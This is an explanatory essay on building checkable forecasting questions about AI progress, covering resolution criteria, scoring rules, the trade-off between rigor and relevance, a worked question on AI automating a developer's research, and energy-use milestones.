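# Measurable milestone questions for forecasting AI progress: how they are built and what they miss

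## Why forecasts about AI need questions that can be settled

A milestone question asks whether, or when, a specific, checkable event in AI progress will happen. Forecasters write such questions because the claims people most want to judge are usually too vague to check. For example, "AI will transform the world by 2040" includes a date but leaves open what counts as a transformation and who would decide whether it had happened.

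Suppose that in 2040 most office workers hand part of their day's work to AI systems, the world economy grows one percentage point a year faster than it did in the 2020s, and unemployment is about the same. Two people who disagreed in 2026 about whether AI would transform the economy could both say they were right, one citing the change in office work and the other the employment figures. They agree on every fact about 2040, but they can't settle the dispute because they didn't decide beforehand which facts would matter.

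Real disagreements about AI can end the same way. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* brought together the writers of two widely read 2025 forecasts. The *AI 2027* group expects AI to "radically transform the world" within a decade, perhaps as far as superintelligence and Dyson swarms (fleets of solar collectors around the Sun). Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect gradual, year-on-year improvement, as with earlier technologies. But electricity also transformed the world gradually, so members of either camp could agree with the sentence about 2040 despite expecting very different futures, and could later say they were right across a wide range of outcomes.

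The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied expert prediction for decades, thinks such vagueness is useful to pundits. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) said they have learned to appear to take a risk without taking one. They describe a vivid scenario but give no conditions, time frame or likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy. Forecasting tournaments, in which many people answer the same questions, require explicit probabilities for well-defined outcomes in well-defined periods.

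### Why "AGI" and "transformative AI" settle nothing by themselves

An obvious repair is to swap "transform the world" for a technical term. The two most common candidates turn out to be little better.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition, test or threshold, and there is no generally accepted test. Earlier that year, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Brockman had put himself at "70 to 80% there", while Huang already considered AGI achieved because he defined it modestly, as an AI agent that builds a briefly viral app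 worth a billion dollars.

Researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions and has yet to arrive by others. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates it to the first large language models, because they could take on an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, a pioneer of the field, objects that a truly intelligent system would need far less text and computation to learn. Informed people looking at the same models would therefore disagree on the answer to "Will AGI exist by the end of 2026?" if the question did not define AGI.

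The term "transformative AI" was meant to be more concrete. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy uses it for AI that brings on a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. But Muehlhauser conceded in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter this definition misunderstand it, partly because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" sounds so similar. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compared four definitions of the term and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. One relied on a significant change in economically useful work, but this sets only a lower bound, and the definition doesn't specify what counts as "economically useful work".

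The arrival date of transformative AI is also ambiguous. It could mean the year somebody builds the system, the year firms put it to work, or the year the change appears in national accounts. Those years might be a decade or more apart, so a forecaster who predicts 2035 has to say which one she means.

Governments and companies need checkable terms as much as forecasters do. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that concepts such as AGI need wording that permits reliable assessment. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in late 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers prove their safeguards before they pass successive thresholds of capability. It named perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the most promising basis for those thresholds, to be used alongside other evaluations. It added that interpreting such standards would still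 take some judgment.

### The parts of a question

Written rules, called resolution criteria, turn a claim into a question that a person can settle. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), a plan for forecasting tournaments about threats to human survival, sketches a diagram in which one branch reads that AI is "strong at software engineering" by 2030. The measure is a score above 70% on APPS, a collection of programming problems. That gives an event, a threshold and a rough date, which is enough for a diagram, but a forecasting question needs more detail. The table completes the question; the exact date and the last three rows are invented for illustration.

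| Part | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What has to happen | An AI system attempts the APPS problems |
| Threshold | How much of it | It solves more than 70% of them |
| Date | By when | Before January 1, 2030, UTC |
| Source | Where to look for the answer | The published results of a named evaluator |
| Resolver | Who declares the answer | The staff of the forecasting platform |
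| Fallback rule | What to do if the source fails | Use a second named evaluator; if neither publishes, cancel the question |

Each part of a question can go wrong on its own. Problems with the event usually come from ambiguous ordinary words. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat at a menu price below $100. In late 2021 it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" or even "restaurant" meant, and the bettors needed an arbiter.

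A clear question can still be of little interest if its threshold is badly placed. The online guide *Best practices for question writing* gives the example of asking when machines could do 100% of jobs. The answer may differ greatly from the answer for 99.999%, because a few odd occupations (the guide suggests underwater basket weaving) could remain unautomated for reasons unrelated to AI progress.

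"By 2030" can mean before the year begins or before it ends, so the *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a large forecasting website, ask for a full date and a time zone. Question writers also need to decide whether they are asking what an institution will announce, such as when the World Health Organization will declare a pandemic over, or asking about the fact itself and naming the institution only as a convenient source. The second is more common, and Metaculus assumes it unless the writer stresses otherwise. It tells writers who want the true answer to list fallback sources.

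Tetlock's "Clairvoyance Test", which Metaculus applies to submissions, checks all the parts of a question at once. A question passes if a clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitively whether the event happened. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" is hard to settle this way, because she would have to ask how to tell one kind of goal from the other. A question that passes can still lead to disputes, but they will be about cases nobody foresaw rather than the meaning of the main terms.

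### How a forecast earns a score

A forecaster answers with a probability, and a scoring rule converts that probability and the eventual outcome into a number. The classic rule comes from the United States Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for forecasts of rain. For *n* forecasts it reads

P = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

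where *fᵢⱼ* is the probability that forecast *i* gave to outcome *j*, and *Eᵢⱼ* is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to a milestone and therefore 30% to its absence. If the milestone arrives, her score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. If it does not, her score is (0.7 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.98. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.5 whatever happens.

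Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42 if she says so. If she says 100%, she expects a worse score of 0.60, because she has a 30% chance of scoring 2. Brier wanted a rule that gave forecasters no reason to "play the system" by stating something other than what they think. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the project's forecasts were scored by the same formula. The project's team, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services.

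The formula can't be computed until someone enters a 1 or a 0 for *E*, and the two neighbors would enter different numbers for "AI will transform the world by 2040." The same 70% forecast would then score 0.18 with one neighbor's entry and 0.98 with the other's, a gap wider than the one between a perfect forecaster and a coin-tosser.

One settled question is also weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose two forecasters face events that each have a true chance of 70%, and one always says 70% while the other always says 60%. The better forecaster leads by only 0.02 per question on average, while luck typically shifts the difference on each question by about 0.18 in either direction. It takes roughly 340 independent questions before her lead reaches twice its standard error. Measuring accuracy on AI therefore requires many settled questions, which is a reason to prefer questions that are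 easy to settle and come due soon.

For very unlikely events, Karger and colleagues prefer a logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If a one-in-a-hundred event occurs, Brier's rule gives nearly the same score to a forecaster who said 1% (1.96) and one who said 0.1% (2.00). Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9, and a forecaster who said "impossible" scores minus infinity, which no later forecasts can offset.

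### Letter and spirit

Clear criteria can also create a problem, because the resolver has to apply the text of the criteria (the letter of the question) even when it doesn't match what the asker meant to learn (the spirit). A question can resolve yes when the development the asker cared about hasn't happened, or no when it has.

A false alarm occurs when a milestone is reached but the underlying claim is false. *Best practices for question writing* gives the example of the question "Will an AI lab have been nationalized by 2024?" If a government took over Ford for reasons to do with car manufacturing, the answer would be yes because Ford has a research division for self-driving cars, even though no state had moved to take control of AI.

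A miss occurs when a milestone is not reached even though the claim it was meant to test is true. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a real example, a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the question resolved "no" because the criteria required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. AI questions can also miss because nobody tries to reach the milestone. If a question is about whether AI will play the video game Angry Birds at a superhuman level, and the yearly competition attracts little interest, the answer depends on whether a capable team enters and hardly at all on what AI could do.

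Better drafting would have fixed the Ford question, by counting only takeovers motivated by AI work, and the missile question, by accepting other official sources. It can do less for the APPS question. Even under flawless rules, an AI system might fairly solve 75% of the problems and still be of modest use to a software company that spends most of its time maintaining old code and working out what customers want. Metaculus asks question writers not to let a headline claim more than the criteria support, and "strong at software engineering" does claim more. A more modest headline would be accurate but would bring the asker no closer to her answer, because the gap between the test and the work it stands for comes from the choice of milestone rather than the wording.

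Whether a miss or a false alarm matters more depends on how the milestone is used. An agency that plans to tighten safety rules once a milestone is reached should worry more about misses, because a miss means it doesn't act. A false alarm is more expensive for a company that plans to rebuild its business on the same signal.

### Rigor against relevance

Wording that prevents false alarms and misses usually narrows the question, sometimes so much that it no longer matters to the person who asked it. Forecasters call this the rigor-relevance trade-off. Warren Hatch, the chief executive of the forecasting firm Good Judgment, illustrated it for business readers in Luckbox with two questions. Managers wanted to know what market conditions would look like after the pandemic, but nobody could have scored an answer. A question about the average US tariff on Chinese imports on January 31, 2022 is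 easy to score, but few managers could plan a business around the answer.

A question can be clear and important but take too long to settle. We may not know for decades whether the world economy will ever double in a single year, and Karger and colleagues point out that by then it may be too late to act on the answer. Staff time is also limited, so Metaculus rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it judges them important enough. Critics of the early tournaments complained that such limits led to trivial questions.

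Karger and colleagues do not think any single question is free of weaknesses, so they want a portfolio of questions whose weaknesses offset one another, with some that are easy to resolve but of doubtful relevance and others that plainly matter but are hard to resolve. Their example of a long-run outcome is a "4th Industrial Revolution" in which rapid advances in AI cause major dislocations in white-collar work by about 2040. In 2015 experts nominated three early warning signs for it. They were told to pick signs that correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and weakly with one another, so that each adds something the others lack.

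Karger and colleagues propose Reciprocal Scoring for questions that nobody can resolve in time. Two separate teams of proven forecasters each predict the other team's median forecast, and both learn within days how close they came. However, the teams may agree because they share a misconception, a weakness the researchers acknowledge for teams that judge policies. They also concede that no one knows how quickly the link between early signs and distant outcomes fades, and that no objective method guarantees a good choice of signs. Their paper was a research plan, and they called its projected gains guesswork. The argument for a portfolio of questions is still persuasive, because it assumes only that different questions fail for different reasons.

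Candidate milestones for AI fall into four kinds. Energy milestones measure how much power humanity, or its computers, will use. A thousandfold rise would be hard to overlook, though AI might not be the cause. Compute milestones count the arithmetic operations developers buy to train a model, but don't measure what the model can do. Capability milestones measure performance directly, but only on the tasks in the test. Milestones of work and economic output, such as jobs automated, revenue and growth, come closest to what most people mean by "transform the world", but they arrive late, and recessions, wars and policy also affect them.

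## Turning a claim into a question, step by step

In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, responded to a White House request for advice on a national AI plan. It wrote on its website that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every digital interface that an office worker uses, work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections.

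This claim has a near date and a list of properties, so it is much closer to a usable question than "AI will transform the world by 2040". But even a clairvoyant couldn't answer it, because nobody has specified how to compare a model with a Nobel laureate or on which day "early 2027" ends.

The claim also lacks a probability, and Anthropic's own documents imply different ones. In its letter to the White House's science office, Anthropic (2025) wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but it also wrote, without hedging, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a November 2025 Redwood Research post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt takes "we expect" to mean more than 50% and "could" to mean perhaps 25%, and he settles on about 50% as Anthropic's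 intended probability for early 2027.

That choice affects how much credit or blame Anthropic can get. Under Brier's rule, where lower scores are better, a 50% forecast scores 0.5 whatever happens, while a 25% forecast scores 0.125 if powerful AI doesn't arrive and 1.125 if it does. Greenblatt's forecast of about 6% would score 0.007 if it doesn't arrive and 1.77 if it does.

### Six steps from claim to question

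The three tests and the July 2027 cutoff below are Greenblatt's. The rest of the question's wording is an invented illustration.

The first step in drafting a question is to choose something that would leave evidence people could inspect. No evidence would convince everyone that an AI system matches Nobel laureates in intellect, so Greenblatt asked which work such a system could take over. He inferred that powerful AI could do virtually all of AI research and development by itself. It could also do virtually all the remote work in scientific research at most companies in most relevant fields, taken one company at a time, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI systems obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he counts the prediction as false. He thinks AI research is the easiest of the three to judge, at least for employees of AI companies,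 which will try to automate their own work as soon as they can.

So "powerful AI systems will emerge" becomes "an AI system will be able to do a developer's AI research and development". The new wording drops biology, robots and laboratory equipment. It also treats passing one test as confirmation of the prediction, whereas Greenblatt said only that failing all three would refute it. If a system could run AI research but was mediocre at chemistry, the question would resolve yes even though the original prediction had not come true.

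The word "do" needs a threshold, because it could mean writing most of the code or running the whole laboratory. Greenblatt requires the system to make progress without human help, at a rate at least comparable to what people would achieve with the same data and computing power, though people may still settle an occasional trade-off between priorities. "Do a developer's AI research and development" becomes "run a developer's AI research and development for 90 days, at least as fast as its human researchers would with the same data and computing power". The trial lasts 90 days because a shorter one might only show that the system could carry out plans people had left behind.

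A threshold this high misses partial automation. Greenblatt expects the last few skills to take a lot of effort, so AI could do nearly all of a company's engineering for a long time while the answer stayed no. A question about engineering alone would set a lower threshold, but meeting it might have a limited effect on AI progress. He estimates that engineers who were effectively ten times faster might speed up that progress by only about 70%.

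The next step is to specify the date and the source. Greenblatt reads "early 2027" as the first third of the year and charitably allows the first half. The letter's "or 2027" would allow the whole year, so a system completed in September 2027 would fit the letter but contradict the website. The source is harder to choose because Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would exist, not that outsiders would see it. "In late 2026 or early 2027" becomes "before July 1, 2027, 00:00 UTC, as shown by evidence that the developer or an outside evaluator publishes before January 1, 2028". The six months between the two deadlines leave time for a 90-day trial of a system completed on the last eligible day. If a developer completed such a system in time but kept it secret into 2028, the question would wrongly resolve "no".

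The answer to a forecasting question can depend heavily on how its terms are defined. That same March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later he said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held "on many teams". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated, partly from private conversations with employees, that AI wrote about 90% of merged lines (those added to a shared code base) on a minority of teams and nearer 50% across the company. If every useful line counted, including scripts run once and thrown away, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90%, so the prediction could be true or false depending on the meaning of "code".

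Greenblatt wrote out the rule he used to judge the prediction. He counted code of the kind that Anthropic's employees write or might have written, measured by what enters the company's repositories. He left out code that models generate during their own training, and probably also one-off scripts. Code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI still counted if it was the sort people write. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% for May 2026, fourteen months after the prediction, which leaves open whether the share had passed 90% by then.

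"Productivity" is no easier to define. After Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in the system card (the technical report published with a model) for Mythos Preview, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* listed four things the figure might mean:

- The AI is worth as much as having every employee work four times as fast without it.
- It is worth as much as having four times as many employees.
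- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.
- The figure reflects the fraction of the work that AI does.

Even the first meaning needs converting into a rate of AI progress. In Greenblatt's rough model, the pace of algorithmic research is *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is the factor by which employees speed up and *C* is the factor by which computing power for experiments grows. If employees work four times as fast and computing power stays the same, algorithmic research goes about 2.15 times as fast. He attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress is roughly 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3). He also finds exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 for *L* somewhat plausible, which would make overall progress about 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast, respectively.

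For the question about automated research, the drafter has to define "AI research and development" and "developer". The first can cover writing code, designing and running experiments, and choosing which experiments to pursue, but not collecting data from the physical world, which Greenblatt also sets aside. "A developer" can become "a leading developer", using the definition in *AI safety forecasting questions*, a 2023 list written for Open Philanthropy. The list defines a leading lab as one that has, in the past two years, carried out a training run within two orders of magnitude of the largest ever at the time. These definitions exclude a breakthrough at a small firm and any progress that depends on gathering new data.

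Edge cases are situations in which the criteria give no clear answer or an absurd one. Suppose a developer has a system that could run its research alone, but keeps people in the process because a regulator insists. Anthropic's claim was about what AI could do, so this case should count. To include it, the question writer adds "or do work that the evaluator finds the system did not need" to the criterion "People do no more than settle occasional questions of priority". This brings the question closer to the claim, but the evaluator now has to judge what would have happened without those people.

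Fallbacks deal with missing evidence. Greenblatt's rule covers only the case in which AI systems obviously fall short, and there may be a gap between that and a published demonstration. Answering no throughout the gap would reward skeptics whenever a company was secretive. Canceling the question would avoid this, but forecasters would get no score for their work. A compromise is to let an outside panel answer no if AI systems plainly fell short and cancel if it can't tell. The whole question now reads:

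> Before July 1, 2027, 00:00 UTC, will an AI system be able to run AI research and development at a leading developer for 90 days, at least as fast as that developer's human researchers would with the same data and computing power? People may occasionally decide which work takes priority, or do work that the evaluator finds the system did not need. Research and development covers writing code, designing and running experiments, and choosing which experiments to pursue, but not collecting data from the physical world. A leading developer is one that, in the past two years, carried out a training run at least a hundredth the size of the largest to date. The answer is yes if the developer, or an outside evaluator with access to the system, publishes evidence of this before January 1, 2028. Otherwise, a panel of three outside researchers answers no if AI systems plainly fell short, and cancels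 the question if it cannot tell.

### Earlier signs

An answer in the second half of 2027 comes too late for anyone whose plans depend on whether the prediction is right. Greenblatt wanted earlier milestones, but apart from the remarks about code, he knew of none from Anthropic for early 2026. He therefore worked backward from powerful AI in March 2027, using the *AI 2027* scenario, which reaches a similar level of capability in September 2027. He judged that AI in October 2025 was where the scenario had placed it in June 2025, 27 months before that September. Only 17 months remained until March 2027, so he compressed the scenario's 27 months into 17, about 60% of their original length.

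| Date | What the prediction would imply at AI companies |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast and completes most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; AI completes most two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast; AI completes most tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI can do virtually all research engineering |
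| February 2027 | AI can do virtually all AI research and development |

Greenblatt himself expected a speed-up of about 1.75 times by the end of 2026. If outcomes in June had matched the table, he would have raised his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to about 15%.

The speed-up column has been as hard to read as Greenblatt feared, but it has been of some use. His Redwood Research post on Mythos put the speed-up for research engineering at about 1.75 times by mid-2026, an estimate he described as low in confidence and precision. He hadn't expected that level until the end of the year, though it was still well short of the almost threefold gain in the table's June row. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), he raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15%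 to a bit below 30%.

### How a careful draft can still fail

*Best practices for question writing* lists six ways for a question to fail, and they make a good checklist for the draft above.

Jack Clark said "The singularity is here" at the 2026 annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*. That claim is even more ambiguous than one about "AGI", and no resolver could score it. In the same speech, he described an extreme scenario in which US output reaches about $44 trillion by 2030. This is nearly a forecasting question already, but a drafter would have to ask whether the figure includes inflation.

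A question can be underspecified even when every word is clear. Suppose a question resolves yes if a reputable journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer transcription errors than people do. If an article then reports that the software makes fewer errors on recordings of HR meetings but more almost everywhere else, the wording doesn't settle whether the question resolves yes. The draft on automated research has the same problem, since a system might be able to run a developer's work on language models but not its work on robotics.

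A spurious resolution meets the criteria but has nothing to do with the asker's concern, as with the nationalized car company in the previous section. The guide adapts another example from a real Good Judgment Project question, about whether an incident in the South China Sea would cost lives. The asker was thinking of a military clash in disputed waters, but a battleship accidentally running over a fishing boat would have counted. The draft question could also resolve spuriously, because it counts a lab with a hundredth of the largest developer's training compute as "leading". If that lab's researchers spend their time on minor variations of other people's models, an AI system might take over their work long before it could run research at Anthropic. Limiting the question to the five developers with the largest training runs would mostly fix this.

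In a trivial pathway, the answer depends on some unrelated cause, such as whether a capable team enters the Angry Birds competition. Another of the guide's examples asked how little practice the best AI player of the video game Dota 2 would need in 2020. The answer depended on whether OpenAI chose to build another player. A question about growth in training compute had the same problem, because it partly measured how often anyone ran a big experiment. For the draft question, the trivial pathway is access, because forecasters are in effect predicting company policy if no developer lets evaluators run a 90-day trial.

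Forecasters learn little from a question if its parameters lead them all to the same answer. Asking whether investment in AI research would stay below $100 trillion in 2020 would have taught them little because that sum is larger than the world economy, but they might have disagreed about thresholds between about $30 billion and $100 billion. July 2027 is a good date for comparing Greenblatt's forecast of 6% with the 50% he attributes to Anthropic. It would be a poor date for a group of forecasters who all agreed with his 6%. They would learn more about how their views differ by asking about the end of 2028, for which he gives nearly 30%.

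The last failure is that a question can reward dishonest answers. Suppose a forecaster is asked "Will the world end in 2024?" and believes the chance is 10%. If the world ends, nobody will be around to score her. If it survives, a forecast of 10% scores 0.02 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.0002. Lower scores are better, so she does best by entering the lowest number the website accepts. Brier's rule can't reward honesty here because nobody can penalize a low forecast that proves wrong. Questions about AI catastrophes have the same defect.

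### A three-part criterion and what it leaves open

Parallel, the group behind the guide, also released a database of 76 questions about AI progress. One of them asked whether a neural model would score at least 70% on a high school mathematics exam by 2021, with the exam taken from a 2019 DeepMind paper. Left at that, the question would have had a trivial pathway, since researchers might lose interest in the exam. The criteria therefore gave three routes to yes:

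- A credible report shows a neural model scoring at least 70% on the paper's own set of tasks.
- A council of experts judges it 95% likely that a competent lab could build such a model if it tried.
- The council is 95% confident that a model's result on some other test is equally impressive.

The second route applies if nobody attempts the feat, and the third applies if the field has switched to a different test. Parallel rated the question as highly robust.

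Parallel also acknowledged that it had no good default remedy for overfitting. The best score on a test tends to overstate progress, because picking the highest scorer partly picks models that fit the test rather than the underlying mathematics. Luck alone can cause some of this overstatement. Suppose ten models would each average 66% over many such exams, and chance moves any single result by about three points. The best of the ten will typically score between 70% and 71%, so the question resolves yes even though no model averages 70%.

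The three-part design can't guard against false alarms, because its routes are joined by "or". Each added route is another way for the question to resolve yes, which reduces misses but not false alarms. Reducing false alarms would require a condition joined by "and", such as the winning model also passing a second exam that its developers had never seen. That would bring back some of the misses, because a capable model wouldn't count if nobody wrote and ran the new exam.

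### When clearer wording makes a question worse

*Types of specification problems in forecasting* sorts faulty questions into three overlapping groups. An ambiguous question has no clear rule for some outcomes. A misaligned question has rules that, however clear, don't match what its writer meant to ask. An uncompelling question may have neither problem but attract few forecasters because it bores them, which matters most on websites where people forecast out of interest rather than for money.

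These faults hurt different people. When a question is ambiguous, forecasters may see their work canceled or have to guess how an arbiter thinks. Who misalignment hurts depends on whether forecasters notice it. If they expect the question's wording to diverge from its intent, they forecast the wording, and the asker gets an answer to something she didn't mean to ask. If they don't, she gets the forecast she wanted, but they lose points on a technicality. With the unconfirmed North Korean missile, forecasters seem to have assumed that the Pentagon would confirm any launch, so their forecasts were still informative.

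Removing ambiguity can make misalignment worse. The draft on automated research has two vague parts, the panel and the judgment about which people the system didn't need. A drafter could delete both and ask whether a leading developer will announce, before July 1, 2027, that AI runs its research. Anyone could resolve that question easily, but it would measure what companies choose to announce, and Amodei's "absolutely true" shows the risk of relying on that. If no precise wording fits the claim, it may be better to leave some room for judgment and appoint a resolver whom forecasters trust to follow the spirit of the question. Even then, the resolver may not be confident in the answer. The arbiter who settled the cultured-meat bet was still unsure afterward that the ruling was correct.

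High stakes can also separate a question's letter from its spirit by giving people a reason to change the outcome. Traders once bet on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. The rule clearly defined the count as the account's total at the end minus the total at the start, so anyone who wanted to exploit it could see that deletions would lower the count. Someone paid him a couple of hundred dollars on a live stream and offered more if he deleted tweets. He did, and several people made over $10,000.

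### Shared definitions and house rules

Writing all this afresh for every question is slow. Parallel's *AI Forecasting Dictionary* (2019) offered standard definitions that question writers could cite with a short tag, such as "ai-dict-v1.0.4". One sample question asks whether anyone will train a superhuman player of the video game StarCraft with less than $10,000 of publicly available computing power by 2025. The tag includes a version number, so if the dictionary's editors later improve the definition of "superhuman", an old question keeps the version its forecasters relied on. The sample tags cite versions 1 and 2, but the latest release listed is 0.3.0. A drawback of shared definitions is that a flaw in one entry affects every question that cites it.

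Metaculus relies on rules for writers instead. Its rules to define terms, name authoritative sources, list edge cases and add fallbacks match the steps above. Others would cause trouble for the draft on automated research. Only Metaculus administrators can resolve questions, so the outside panel could only advise them. The administrators would also need far longer than the 15 minutes the site normally allows. Writers would have to find any loopholes before forecasting begins, because Metaculus strongly discourages later changes, which could alter what earlier forecasters thought they were predicting.

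When a claim is too broad for one question, Metaculus advises splitting it. "Will the US decline as a world power?" becomes questions about whether the US loses first place in the IMF's ranking of economies before 2050, whether the dollar loses first place among reserve currencies, and whether publicly held debt passes 200% of GDP. Greenblatt's three tests could likewise become three questions, which would restore the chemistry and office work that the single-question draft left out.

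Some questions take too much work to resolve, however well they are written. *AI safety forecasting questions* labels its most important entries by use. Some, such as the size of the largest training run by a given date, suit a forecasting tournament. Others, such as how much the US government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040, look like forecasting questions but may be impossible or too laborious to resolve. Further labels mark questions for longer research, data gathering or Fermi estimates (rough calculations from a few guessed quantities). The line between tournament questions and those too laborious to resolve is "fairly arbitrary", according to the list, and depends on the website: Metaculus expects rigor, while the prediction market Manifold accepts almost any question.

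Some questions are hard to resolve for reasons other than the effort required. One question on the list is how much risk of human extinction or permanent AI takeover would come from the first training run ten times the size of GPT-4's. A council could announce a number, but according to the list this may have little point, because the council wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters it was scoring.

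How long it takes to settle the question about automated research depends on how close the prediction comes to being true. If AI systems in July 2027 still need people to plan and check most of their research, the panel can answer no in an afternoon. If a developer reports that its researchers now do little except set priorities, the panel will need access to the company and a comparison with how fast those researchers would have worked without the AI systems, which will probably take months.

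## Energy use and the share of the Sun's output as milestones

A question about energy use needs much less judgment than one about whether AI can run a developer's research, where a panel has to decide how much the remaining people contributed. Energy is a physical quantity that statisticians already add up every year. A thousandfold rise would be hard to fake because it would require power plants and factories that anyone could see. The answer also doesn't depend on whether advanced AI turns out to be a language model, a population of robots or something nobody has designed yet.

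Astronomers who speculate about life on other planets use energy for similar reasons. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilizations by whether they command the energy of a planet (Type I), a star (Type II) or a galaxy (Type III). Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use a version of his scale with decimals:

*K* = (1/10) log₁₀(*P* / 10⁶ W)

where *P* is the power available to the civilization. Humanity uses about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, which gives a *K* of 0.73. Using a thousand times as much would raise it to 1.03, slightly past Type I.

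### The thousandfold question

In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from 2023, the moderator Oliver Habryka asked three people when "humanity or its descendants" would use 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch had each spent hundreds of hours on AI forecasts, and each gave a probability distribution. A commenter later read Kokotajlo's median as 2031 and Erdil's as 2177, a gap of 146 years, whereas their medians for the automation of remote jobs were 36 years apart.

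Even the median forecast of Erdil, the skeptic, requires growth to speed up. A thousandfold rise in energy use by 2177, his median year, means average growth of about 4.6% a year. World energy use grew by about 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024, according to *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026). Kokotajlo's median requires energy use to double every ten months on average.

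Habryka called both of his questions "very far from a perfect operationalization of AI risk". He thought most people would give later dates for them than for the arrival of advanced AI, and he warned that the graphs were rough, especially in the tails. He asked the questions only to bring out the differences between the three forecasters, which the energy question did quickly. Erdil said he was generally skeptical of arguments with wild conclusions, especially the one for a thousandfold rise within 10 or 20 years. Another participant replied that models and debate are better guides to truth than how wild a conclusion seems. They saw no obvious way to settle the disagreement and moved on to remote jobs.

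### The arithmetic

The Metaculus question *When will humanity use more than one millionth of the sun's energy output?* (2020) has a far higher threshold. On February 23, 2025, it had 63 forecasters and a median of 2314. The forecasters put a quarter of the probability before 2103 and another quarter after 4319, including 18% beyond the year 10,000. About five weeks earlier, the question had 62 forecasters and a median of 2272, so the median moved by 42 years while the number of forecasters rose by one. The question closes in December 9999, so forecasters who expect a late date cannot expect to see their forecasts scored.

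The distance to both thresholds is easy to work out. World energy supply passed 600 exajoules (EJ, 10¹⁸ joules) for the first time in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source of new energy in 2025*. Dividing by the number of seconds in a year gives 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so one millionth of its output is 3.8 × 10²⁰ watts, about 20 million times what humanity uses. If energy use grows by a constant fraction *r* each year, the number of years it takes to grow by a factor *F* is

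*t* = ln *F* / ln(1 + *r*)

| Growth in energy use | Time to 1,000 times today's use | Time to one millionth of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | About 350 years | About 850 years |
| 15% a year | 49 years | 120 years |
| Doubling every year | 10 years | 24 years |
| Doubling every month | 10 months | 2 years |

The first row is close to the long-run trend, and the Energy Institute's *Global electrification reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs* (2026) reports growth of 1.7% for 2025. Nachtrieb and Smith think AI could raise growth in electricity demand to 15% a year, a rate they take from the past five years of growth in data centers. Five years is a short record to extend over decades. The last two rows correspond to estimates, discussed below, for an economy run by robots.

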